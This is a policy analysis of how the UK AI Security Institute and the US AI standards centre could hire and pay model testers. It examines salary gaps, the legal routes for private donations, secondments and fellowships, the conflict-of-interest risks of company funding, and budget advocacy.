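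Some candidates also face a political barrier. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the US centre after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. If other applicants conclude that experience at certain companies disqualifies them, the centre loses many of the people who know most about the models it tests, even with pay reform.

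### Is pay really the problem?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, thinks pay is a large part of what keeps experts out. He told Congress in July 2026 that the experts the US centre needs could easily make more money in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or short spells in government, an approach that assumes most of them will not take a government salary for a whole career.

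AISI grew from 14 researchers to more than 100 technical staff in under three years, with technical jobs paying £145,000 or less. Its recruits include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This suggests that pay was not the binding limit on AISI's hiring, since the salary was high enough for those hundred or so people.

This evidence covers only the people who accepted offers. AISI might have made 110 offers to get its hundred staff, or 300. It might find it easy to hire promising 25-year-olds and very hard to hire people who have run large research teams. The Commission calls its pilot a success without saying how many people applied, how many received offers, or how many turned them down. With those numbers, and the reasons people gave for declining, a funder could tell whether higher pay would bring in many more researchers.

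The government seems to think pay matters for its most senior hires. It would have had little reason to offer £230,000 for a Chief Research Officer if it expected a suitable person to accept £145,000. The same seems true of less senior technical roles, since AISI probably wouldn't have used an allowance to nearly double civil service salaries if base pay alone attracted enough good people.

The rival claim is that mission, computing power, model access and speed matter more than pay, and AISI recruits on this basis. Its adverts promise access to unreleased models, ample computing power, freedom from product pressure and direct influence on government. The Indian Express reported that Davies chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard. But job adverts are written to attract applicants, and one employee's decision doesn't show how many others made the opposite choice.

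The pay gap is the best evidence that things other than pay matter to researchers. A researcher who accepts $194,000 from AISI when she could earn $241,000 at a company's London office gives up $47,000 a year, not counting shares, so she must value something else about the job. That could be the mission, shorter hours, London, or a belief that two years at AISI will help her get a better job later.

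Comparing the EU's AI Office with AISI can't isolate the effect of pay on hiring. The AI Office pays much less than AISI and has had more trouble hiring, but it also hires more slowly and has unclear plans for obtaining computing power. Both of these would make recruiting harder too.

The two claims also conflict less than they seem to. An attractive mission increases the pay cut a candidate will accept, and the salary AISI offers determines how large that cut must be. Suppose a researcher earns £315,000 and would give up £150,000 a year to work there. AISI's best offer requires her to give up £170,000, so she declines, but she would accept £165,000. She would consider the job only because of the mission, and pay is what stops her from taking it. Her colleague would give up only £50,000, so no offer AISI could plausibly make would be enough. A third researcher would have come for £120,000,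 which is less than AISI's best offer.

Model access affects recruitment in the same way. When AISI went without Anthropic's newest model in September 2026, it temporarily lost one of the better reasons it could give recruits for taking a pay cut. An institute that can no longer offer unusual work has to compete on salary, and other employers will outbid it.

There is a strong case that pay keeps out some senior researchers, but only a weak one that it is AISI's main constraint. At the US centre, the budget is probably a tighter limit than pay. FedScoop reports that the centre's funding has been $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, so it could find far more Americans willing to work for $197,200 than it could afford to hire.

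### What would it cost to match outside pay?

Hiring 20 senior researchers at £145,000 each would cost AISI about £3.3 million a year, including pension contributions. Matching the top of the companies' usual range, $422,000 (about £315,000), would add £170,000 per researcher, or £3.4 million a year for all 20. This increase ignores employer taxes and assumes that all the extra pay goes into the allowance, which doesn't add to pension costs.

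The table repeats this calculation for other outside salaries and for the US centre, starting from £145,000 and $197,200. The last column shows how much of the US cost is above $253,100, the most that critical position pay allows without the President's approval.

| Outside salary to match | AISI, extra per year | US centre, extra per year | US cost above the $253,100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $241,000, bottom of the companies' range | £0.7m | $0.9m | None |
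| $340,000, top of METR's range | £2.2m | $2.9m | $1.7m |
| $422,000, top of the companies' range | £3.4m | $4.5m | $3.4m |
| $724,000, exceptional roles | £7.9m | $10.5m | $9.4m |

AISI could find £3.4 million a year, which is less than 6% of the £60 million planned for 2026/27. The extra £120 million the government has promised would cover it for 35 years. But AISI lacks permission to pay researchers this much. Each would have a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of about £240,000, more than three times the largest allowance in the September advert. The Chief Research Officer's salary shows that the government can approve unusual pay for one leader, but approving it for 20 researchers with no leadership role would be a much bigger step.

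The US centre would need both money and new rules. An extra $4.5 million is 45% of the $10 million it received in fiscal 2026. If the personnel office approved critical position pay for all 20 posts, the centre could legally spend $1.1 million of that on raising salaries to $253,100. Paying the other $3.4 million in salaries would require the President's approval or a new law. The House bill on the centre would authorise $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has said the real need is closer to $100 million. Congress could appropriate either sum without raising the pay cap. It is also a difficult question whether a private donor could lawfully pay the difference in the US.

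These estimates are probably too low. They leave out shares, and the companies' figures come from Europe. They also leave out raises for AISI's existing staff, who would probably ask for more if 20 new colleagues earned more than twice as much as they did. If 100 technical staff each received the same £170,000 increase, the cost would be £17 million a year, over a quarter of the planned budget.

The increase would also go to people who would have joined without it. If 15 of the 20 researchers would have come for £145,000, the £3.4 million would attract only five extra people, at £680,000 each. At existing salaries, the same money would employ another 20 researchers. AISI should therefore spend it on more posts if it is turning away good applicants, and on higher pay if good applicants are declining its offers.

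## Can private donors lawfully pay for government AI work?

Private donors can lawfully pay for government AI work in both Britain and the US, as long as the money goes to an institution rather than to an official. A private donor who tops up a US federal employee's salary commits a crime, and so does the employee, which rules out the simplest way of closing the pay gap. Donors can still give to the Commerce Department, or pay for experts whom universities and non-profits lend to the US centre. Britain's rules are looser, and AI companies, including two whose models AISI tests, already contribute to British programmes.

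A donor with $1 million (about £746,000) who wants governments to do more AI testing could send the money to any of seven places.

| Where the $1m goes | Lawful? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary top-ups at the US centre | No | – |
| The Commerce Department's gift fund | Yes, if the department accepts it | The Commerce Secretary, within the gift's terms |
| A university or non-profit that lends staff to the US centre | Yes | The lender employs them and the centre directs their work |
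| A foundation attached to NIST | Only if Congress creates one | The foundation's board |
| AISI itself | Yes, if the Cabinet Office accepts it | The Cabinet Office, under Treasury rules |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Yes | AISI and the project's advisers |
| Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab | Yes, once it takes donations | The lab |

### The ban on topping up salaries

A donor who paid a $50,000 annual salary supplement to each of 20 testers at the US centre would be committing an offence, as would the testers who accepted it, even if they all had good intentions. The supplement would lift someone at the $197,200 pay cap above the bottom of the range that leading AI companies pay in Europe. OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209* reproduces the statute, which punishes anyone who receives "any contribution to or supplementation of salary" for federal work from outside the federal government, and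 anyone who pays it. The Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 209* (2004) summarises the rule: only the United States may pay employees for their official duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

The ban has exceptions. One allows states, counties and cities to contribute to a federal salary, so California could lawfully top up a tester's pay even though a wealthy Californian could not.

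A more useful exception covers special government employees, who work for the government for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. A donor could pay eight specialists $125,000 each to work at the centre on this basis for 130 days, about half the working year. They would still be subject to the law on financial conflicts of interest.

The other exceptions are narrow. A charity can pay for a federal employee's training. An outside organisation can pay the moving costs of someone on a government fellowship, but only if a statute or presidential order created the programme and the appointment lasts no more than a year, plus at most a short extension. The statute also lets companies keep paying employees they send to agencies under one exchange programme, but the original law allowed new exchanges only until the end of 2007.

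The ban does not reach payments made before the recipient joins the government. The Supreme Court held this in *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the leading case on the ban, which concerned lump sums that Boeing had paid to employees leaving for government jobs. An AI company could therefore give an engineer a large sum before she joins the US centre. But if the payment was unusual and exceeded $10,000, federal ethics rules would generally keep her off matters involving the company for two years, including tests of the models she knows best.

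### Why the centre can't simply use volunteers

The salary ban doesn't apply to people who serve without pay, so the donor might cover a tester's living costs while she works at the centre unpaid. But the Antideficiency Act, which stops agencies from spending money they don't have, also forbids them to accept voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress feared that volunteers would later ask for wages and that it would feel obliged to pay them.

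An agency can usually accept free work from someone who agrees in writing beforehand never to claim pay. It can't do so where the law fixes the salary for the job, as it does for most civil service posts, because the employee can't waive that salary. The centre could therefore take on an unpaid outside consultant more easily than an unpaid member of staff.

### Giving to the Commerce Department

GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the congressional audit office's handbook on federal spending, treats donations to the government separately from donations to individual employees. The $1 million is much more likely to be lawful as a donation to the government, though it must first comply with the rule against augmentation.

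Congress controls agencies partly by limiting their money. If the US centre could add $1 million from a donor to $10 million from Congress, it could do 10% more than Congress had chosen to pay for. The law therefore requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, unless another law lets their agency keep it. Without such a law, the gift would go to general federal revenue, not the centre.

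The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, has such a law, which lets the Secretary of Commerce accept gifts that help the department's work. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund, and the department spends them on the Secretary's order, following the donor's terms as closely as possible. A donor could therefore specify that the $1 million is for testing AI models for biological risks. The Secretary could turn the gift down, and the donor would have no say in which models the centre tested or what it published.

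The donation could probably pay ordinary salaries, since the money would by then belong to the government. At the $250,000 per tester assumed earlier, it would pay for four testers for a year, at salaries within the federal pay cap. The centre would need another gift or a larger appropriation to keep them after that.

### Lending people to the centre

An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) can get around the federal pay cap. The person works at the agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, but stays on the payroll of a university, a state or local government, or an eligible non-profit. The two organisations agree how to split the cost, and the home employer can cover all of it. The person's usual salary can exceed the federal maximum, and it is not an illegal supplement because the Act provides for this arrangement, though a special bonus for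 going to the centre might be one.

The donor would give the $1 million to the lender. At $300,000 per expert per year, the money would pay for three experts for a year, with $100,000 left over. The centre would decide whether to take them and would supervise their work. They would be subject to most of the same conflict-of-interest laws as federal employees.

Companies can't lend staff this way, so an OpenAI engineer would have to move to a university or non-profit first. She would then normally have to work there in a permanent job for at least 90 days before an assignment could begin. A non-profit also has to show that it provides services such as research or professional advice to governments or universities. These rules make it hard for a donor to set up a shell organisation just to pay testers, but an established non-profit can raise money to pay them, as some fellowship schemes do.

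### A foundation for NIST

Congress has created non-profit foundations that raise private money for several federal science agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes one for NIST and uses the CDC Foundation as an example. Congress authorised that foundation in 1992 to support the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. It is an independent charity, so it can take donations and spend them faster and more flexibly than the agency can.

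The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), a bill introduced in April 2025, would set up a Foundation for Standards and Metrology to do the same for NIST. (Metrology is the science of measurement.) The foundation could pay for fellowships, stipends, housing and health insurance for "NIST associates", guest researchers and others who work with NIST but are not its employees. The salary ban would not apply to them. With the donor's $1 million, the foundation could bring in three or four guest researchers at roughly what they could earn outside government, or transfer the money to NIST.

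A donor would have less control over a gift to the foundation than over a direct grant to a university. An unpaid board with 11 voting members would run the foundation. The foundation's rules would have to limit donors' power to choose how it used their money or who received it. NIST's director would sit on the board without a vote, and nobody from the foundation could have administrative control over a federal employee. NIST could give the foundation $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, so one $1 million gift might equal the whole public contribution for a year.

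Congress has been slow to act on the bill. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in June 2024, and Brazille (2024), in *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House*, described support from both parties. The current Senate bill had not moved since the day it was introduced, according to a June 2026 record in Congress Docket's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025). The House companion bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *HR2582* (2025). The House Science Committee did not include it in its July markup, *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026).

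The House Science Committee has been keener to write the US centre into law, and voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill to do so. The draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the centre no gift authority of its own, though the Commerce Department's general authority would presumably still cover it. It would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal pay rules, which would reduce the need for private help with salaries. It also calls for yearly recommendations on filling gaps in expertise through fellowships and temporary postings from outside government.

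### The British rules

Britain has no statute equivalent to the American ban on salary supplements, but its Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to accept benefits that might reasonably appear to compromise their judgement. A tester who took £40,000 a year from OpenAI would clearly break the Code. The answer is less clear for a top-up from a charity with no stake in AI, but AISI would almost certainly need its department's approval to allow one.

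A gift to AISI is legally a gift to its department, now the Cabinet Office. Under the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, departments may accept gifts and should keep a register of them. But AISI can't automatically spend the money, because a department can keep income only within limits that Parliament and the Treasury have approved, and must hand over the rest. The donor should therefore get the Treasury's agreement before paying, or the £746,000 might not increase AISI's budget.

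If AISI could spend the full amount on researchers at the top of its normal pay scale, the gift would cover about four of them for a year, including pension contributions. Their pay would still need the usual approvals.

The Cabinet Office has separate guidance on sponsorship, in which a company typically pays for an event or campaign and gets publicity in return. Departments must avoid deals that give the sponsor undue influence or appear to do so, and they disclose sponsorships worth more than £5,000. A test of the sponsor's own AI model would be very poorly suited to sponsorship.

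Secondments are easier in Britain than in the US, because companies, as well as universities and charities, can lend staff. A secondee to the civil service can usually stay for up to two years without winning an open competition. The department often reimburses the home employer for the secondee's salary but doesn't have to. A donor could pay the salary instead, while AISI would direct the person's work and manage any conflicts of interest. An AI company could also send AISI an engineer at its own expense, although the engineer would be judging their own employer or its competitors.

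### What companies already give in Britain

The Alignment Project shows how AISI can take company money without using it to pay testers. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. The UK government also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and other private funders as backers. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia support the fund too. The first grants went to projects in eight countries. Researchers can also get computing power and regular advice from AISI's scientists.

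If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, each would get an average of £450,000. At that rate, the donor's £746,000 would pay for one or two more projects and no testers.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is larger and has a different purpose, which is to use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the British government's explainer, describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The government also wants philanthropists to contribute, so the lab may become the easiest place in Britain to make a large private gift.

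On paper, the two companies are giving up to twice as much as the government. But the lab can't pay a biologist with model credits, and the companies set the prices that determine what the credits are worth. Even at face value, Anthropic's £100 million commitment is modest, at about 1% of its operating expenses last year, which exceeded $12 billion according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

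### Should the companies being tested pay?

The objection to this money is that a public body may be lenient with a company that helps fund it, even if the company asks for nothing. An AISI director who hopes OpenAI will contribute to the next round of grants has a reason to soften a critical report, or to delay it until after the company has decided. Even if she ignores the money, outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable report.

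Routing a donation through a foundation doesn't necessarily keep the donor and agency staff apart. The US National Institutes of Health planned a $100 million trial of moderate drinking, and alcohol companies pledged most of the money through the agency's foundation, an independent charity. The agency stopped the trial in 2018 after an internal review questioned its design and found that staff had improperly sought the industry's support.

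The bill for a NIST foundation has fairly strict safeguards. The foundation would be audited annually and would publish the name of every donor and any restriction on the use of a gift. Board members and staff could not take part in decisions that affected their own finances. These rules would make an improper deal easier to discover, but they would do little about an official who doesn't want to upset a large donor.

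The Alignment Project's main safeguards are that it has several backers and that its grants go to outside researchers. If OpenAI withdrew, AISI would lose a fifth of the fund but would keep all its testers. The project is led by an expert advisory board whose members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Some members have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The British government named the project's backers in its announcement but gave an amount only for OpenAI, and it did not say whether donors can steer their money towards particular research.

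AISI has criticised OpenAI since taking its money. OpenAI's contribution became public in February 2026, three months before the New York Times reported the red team's success against the company's newest chatbot. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether AISI has toned down or held back other findings.

The companies have more leverage over AISI through access to their models than through donations. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 9% of AISI's planned annual budget, and AISI could replace it from the extra £120 million, but it had no substitute for Mythos 5.1. Refusing the companies' donations would remove one source of pressure, but AISI would still depend on them for access.

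The Biosecurity Lab has less of a conflict because its job is to defend against disease, and AISI will still do the testing. Dependence is the greater worry. If scientists build the lab's tools around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, then when the credits run out, the lab may have to pay full price or spend months switching. The government will also have a reason to stay on good terms with both companies. Personal ties add to the concern. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

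The argument against company funding is strongest for testers' salaries, because the people judging a model would depend on its developer for their pay. It is weaker for research grants paid from a shared fund. Philanthropic money is usually safer than either, but the donor's finances matter. A philanthropist whose fortune is in Anthropic shares, for example, has much the same interest in a favourable test result as Anthropic does.

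## What have fellowships and secondments achieved?

Fellowships have brought technically trained people into the US government, though mostly to advise on policy rather than to test AI models. Two non-profits, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, have together placed more than 200 fellows. Research on similar schemes outside AI suggests that fellowships also keep people in government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. For technical work, the longest record is at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research and has borrowed scientists from universities for at least two decades. Official reviews have examined the cost of these scientists and their conflicts of interest, but have not measured whether they do the job better than permanent staff.

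### How the schemes work

Horizon recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology but have little experience of government. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made, then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists past hosts, including the Commerce Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The fellowship had more than 85 fellows and alumni by mid-2025, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025).

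TechCongress sends technologists only to Congress, where they do much the same work as other staff. Sixteen fellows began a year there in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026). TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* puts the total number of fellows at 123.

The US government also funds fellowships itself. The US Digital Corps, a two-year scheme for technologists early in their careers, had hired more than 150 people for 25 agencies by August 2024, according to GSA's *USDC celebrates third anniversary* (2024). In December 2025 OPM, the federal personnel office, launched a similar but much larger scheme, the US Tech Force. It planned to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years each, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, with large technology companies helping to train them. Its first terms will not end until 2028, so nobody can yet know how many will stay.

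NSF borrows many staff through IPA assignments. In October 2024 it had about 300 non-federal staff in a workforce of about 2,000, according to NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). Most other agencies seem to use these assignments far less. The Defense Department reported only 64 participants in fiscal 2020, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022), and officials said that few people knew about the programme. GAO found in 2022 that OPM does not know how often agencies use the programme, so there is no reliable total for the whole government.

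In Britain, Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million in 2025 for an Open-Source AI Fellowship, in which specialists spend a year building AI tools for government. AISI has hired some outside experts directly, through its exceptions to open competition. They become employees, so AISI pays them and they can work on any test their clearance allows. This is the most direct of these ways to enlarge the testing team, though it is unclear how many of AISI's technical staff were hired this way.

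### Advisers or testers?

Horizon and TechCongress mostly describe policy work. TechCongress' *Our Impact* lists fellows who helped to organise a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to draft a House report on technology monopolies. One fellow managed an investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations. A Horizon fellow helped to run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. None of this work enabled the government to test more AI models, though it may all have been worthwhile.

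Advisers serve a different purpose in a legislature, where a machine learning researcher can help a senator's office write better questions for a developer and spot a clause that would not work. Such an adviser might also help to pass the law that funds the US centre, but the return on the fellowship would then depend on votes rather than the fellow's technical work.

Horizon places fellows in executive agencies, where they could join a testing team. But a fellow at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, could just as easily work on export controls.

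Pay limits what a standard Horizon fellowship can do for testing. Horizon now offers its main group of fellows $130,000 a year, well below the $197,200 that the US centre can pay its own scientists. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he kept salaries modest because he didn't want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary. That makes sense for a scheme meant to start careers in public service. It also means the scheme mostly attracts people who would accept government pay but don't know how to get into government, and does little to attract senior researchers who have turned that pay down.

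Helping people enter government still matters because federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as private hiring (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025, *Getting Your Foot in the Door*). A fellowship can replace a long application with a training course and a few conversations.

A short placement suits an adviser better than a tester. If a new tester needs three months to learn the centre's tools and get access to its systems, a one-year fellow does nine months of useful testing and a two-year fellow does 21, more than twice as much.

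### What a placement costs

According to Binghamton University, each 2026 Horizon fellow receives a salary plus $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The table adds these up, counting the moving costs once.

| Level | Salary | Cost of one year | Cost of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $78,000 | $101,000 | $199,000 |
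| Fellow | $130,000 | $153,000 | $303,000 |
| Senior fellow | $190,000 or more | $213,000 or more | $423,000 or more |

Recruitment, training and Horizon's own staff cost extra. Grantable compiles American charities' tax filings, and its page *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists three years of expenses totaling $9.7 million. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, also provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. Together, the two sums come to about $150,000 for each of 85 fellows. The true cost could be higher, because much of the spending on the newest fellows came after those three years, or lower, because the two sums may overlap.

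A fellow costs the host almost nothing. The US centre would need about $250,000 a year for a technical employee, on the assumption used earlier, while a donor could supply a mid-level fellow for $153,000. This saves money only if the fellow can do the employee's job, and at that salary the centre would often get someone more junior.

### Do fellows stay in government?

The schemes report high retention. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the charity recommender Founders Pledge, found that every Horizon fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. TechCongress reports that over two-thirds of its fellows remain in the public sector, and 30 of the 123 it has placed became full-time congressional staff. The Digital Corps reported that 95% of its first cohort chose to continue in government.

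These numbers don't show how many fellows would have entered public service anyway. People who apply for a government fellowship already want to work in government. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers with confidence, although the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision.

Linos and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing fellows with finalists who did not get a placement. They used public online profiles to follow the careers of 2,141 people from four American schemes, none of which specialises in AI. They compared how each group's employment changed after the fellowship, which removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time.

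Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed over time but lasted at least eight years. It arose because finalists had gone to work for universities, professional services firms and other private employers, not because they were unemployed or still studying.

The finalists' careers also show why raw retention figures overstate a scheme's effect. About 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point after the fellowship period, so many of the fellows in a scheme with 90% retention would have worked there anyway.

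If an AI fellowship had the same effect, 100 mid-level Horizon fellows would cost $15.3 million for a year and lead to 30 more people working in government the year after. That is $510,000 for each additional person, though the money would also buy a year's work from all 100 fellows. The price would be reasonable for a skilled tester who stayed five years but poor value for someone who left after one.

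The effect for AI specialists could be smaller or larger than in the study. They have better-paid alternatives than most of the people studied, so more of them may leave when their funding ends. But fewer of them may enter government without a fellowship, so a scheme could make more of a difference. The comparison is also imperfect because selectors presumably preferred the finalists who seemed most committed to public service.

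### NSF's borrowed scientists

NSF offers the best test of whether borrowing staff can get around the federal pay cap. In 2012 it paid 54 of its 184 full-time IPA assignees more than $179,700, the top federal salary at the agency, and the highest-paid earned $301,247, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013). Yet NSF's leadership wrote at the time that the agency still struggled to attract the country's leading researchers. Lifting the cap evidently helped, but many leading scientists did not want to leave their laboratories for a temporary government job, even if NSF matched their salaries.

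Staff on loan cost more than permanent staff. The inspector general compared each assignee with the average permanent employee in an equivalent post and found an extra cost of $6.7 million a year, or about $36,400 per person. Higher salaries accounted for $16,400 of the per-person figure. Most of the rest was for living expenses in Washington, trips home to continue research, and more generous benefits. The agency also replaced up to $10,000 a year in lost consulting income.

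NSF then cut the cost of assignees by ending payments for lost consulting income, limiting research trips and, from 2017, requiring most home institutions to pay 10% of salary and benefits. *Rotator Study*, NSF's own evaluation (Freyman, 2022), found that by fiscal 2019 an assignee cost the agency less than a comparable federal employee. This was partly because federal employees had become more expensive.

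That result is less impressive than it sounds. Freyman counted only salary and benefits, leaving out living expenses and research travel, which made up over a third of the extra cost in 2012. Universities also now pay some of what NSF used to pay, so part of the saving is a cost shifted to them. The US centre would still benefit from such a shift, because it could afford more people.

GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that NSF had not fully evaluated the results of its programme of borrowing scientists, partly because assignees work alongside permanent staff and their contributions are hard to separate. GAO recommended an evaluation, and it marked the recommendation as implemented after Freyman's study. But Freyman mostly measured assignees' backgrounds, including their home states, types of university and ethnicity. She did not compare the quality of grant decisions made by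 assignees and permanent staff. An AI institute could do better by recording which tests each borrowed expert designed and whether a developer changed anything as a result.

Universities that lend scientists also benefit. Hoenen and Kolympiris compared departments to which NSF assignees had returned with three control groups. Within two years, new assistant professors in those departments had more research money and were more likely to win small and medium-sized grants, probably because the returning colleague mentored them. This gives universities a reason to lend people, but the gain for science as a whole is less clear, because when one department wins a grant, another often misses out.

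#### Limits on what borrowed staff can do

OPM's guidance lets a borrowed expert lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but not rate, reward or discipline employees. NSF ignored this restriction for years. In October 2024, 27 of its 279 supervisors were non-federal staff, including six of the eight assistant directors who run its scientific directorates. In August 2025 its inspector general told it to stop, and NSF agreed. The US centre could therefore borrow a professor to run a red-teaming project, but a federal employee would still have to be the team's formal supervisor.

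Conflicts of interest are another problem. Temporary staff make up about 30% of the programme officers who decide which NSF grants to fund, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015), and most return to universities that apply for those grants. A computer scientist on loan to the US centre might have a similar conflict if an AI company funds her laboratory. The office's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* recommended better coordination between the offices that vet assignees, so that concerns reach someone who can resolve them. An institute that handles unreleased models would need this coordination from the start.

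### The dispute over funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI was funding advice to legislators who were considering how to regulate it, and that few people outside those offices knew.

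The donor also had ties to companies that Congress might regulate. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Some critics feared that fellows would favour rules, such as licences for advanced models, that large companies could afford but smaller rivals could not. Others complained that Open Philanthropy's network focused too much on long-term dangers and too little on harms that AI was already causing.

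Zwetsloot answered these criticisms in The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month. He said that he had run the project independently, even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it, and that Horizon took no policy positions. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, he said, and Horizon would refuse money from a donor who wanted to influence particular policies. He pointed out that fellows who had worked for AI companies were sometimes among those companies' critics. Some of his examples of fellows' work, such as auditing AI tools for equity, had little to do with catastrophic risk.

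This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy told fellows what to say, for which there is little evidence, but a weaker one to the worry about selection. A donor can influence Congress by choosing which kind of expert to pay for, without giving any instructions. If a scheme draws most of its applicants from circles that worry about catastrophic AI risk, its fellows will tend to share that worry. The host office provides some protection because it chooses the fellow and can ignore her advice, but an office with no other AI expert may not notice when that advice is one-sided.

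Public records identify only some of Horizon's donors. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mainly manage money for other donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

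TechCongress has stricter limits, taking no money from companies and no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder. This doesn't guarantee balanced advice, because several funders can share the same views, but it means the scheme could survive offending one of them.

The same funding would create a sharper conflict inside a testing team, because a fellow at the US centre might be the only person in government who has examined a particular model closely, while a congressional fellow gives a senator one opinion among many.

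### The Senate's plan to audit fellows

The Future of AI Innovation Act would make agencies account for the fellows they use, but it would not cover fellows who work in Congress because it uses a definition of "agency" from a law that applies to the executive branch. For example, the new rules could apply to a Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department but would not apply to one in a senator's office.

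The bill defines a "temporary fellow" as anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow does any work on AI under the Act, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have to certify that the fellow will not perform an "inherently governmental function", meaning work, such as setting policy, that is so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may do it. The agency would have 30 days to send a copy of the certification to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees.

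Each agency's inspector general would also audit the agency's use of fellows every year, checking how many there were, who paid them, what they did, what legal authority they came under, and whether everyone had followed the certification rules. For the executive branch, the audits would answer the main question in the 2023 dispute. They would also produce some of the figures on IPA assignments that OPM has lacked. Under the bill, the results would go to Congress and the budget office, but nobody would be required to publish them.

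What fellows and contractors could do on a testing team depends largely on how lawyers read the ban on governmental functions. They could probably run tests and write up the results, but they might not be allowed to decide what the government concludes about a model. In that case, the centre would need permanent staff senior enough to judge their work. The head of the agency would also have to sign for every contractor and fellow, which could cause delays that use up part of a one-year placement.

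The same bill would make borrowing staff less necessary. It would raise the number of technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority from 15 to 30 and extend that authority to the end of 2035.

An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, MeriTalk reports, but did not become law. The last step BillTrack50 lists for the 2026 version is a reprint in March. The idea also has support in the House, where *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

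## Is it better to fund advocacy or to pay for staff?

Advocacy is probably the better use of a donor's money if it can win the US centre a larger budget for several years. Paying for staff is better if the centre needs a particular expert soon. The two are hard to compare because a grant pays for a known number of staff, while a campaign only changes the chance of a larger budget. The best test case is the administration's request to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. A $1 million campaign for that increase would pay for itself in expected funding if it raised the chance of success by about six percentage points.

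### How Congress sets a budget line

NIST starts work on a budget more than a year before the money arrives. It sends a request to the Commerce Department, which revises it and passes it to the White House budget office. The President then sends Congress one budget for the whole government. In June 2026, according to Gates and Szakal, the fiscal 2028 request was already going through the Commerce Department while Congress was still debating fiscal 2027. Advocates who wait for the President's budget miss the stage at which officials decide how much to request.

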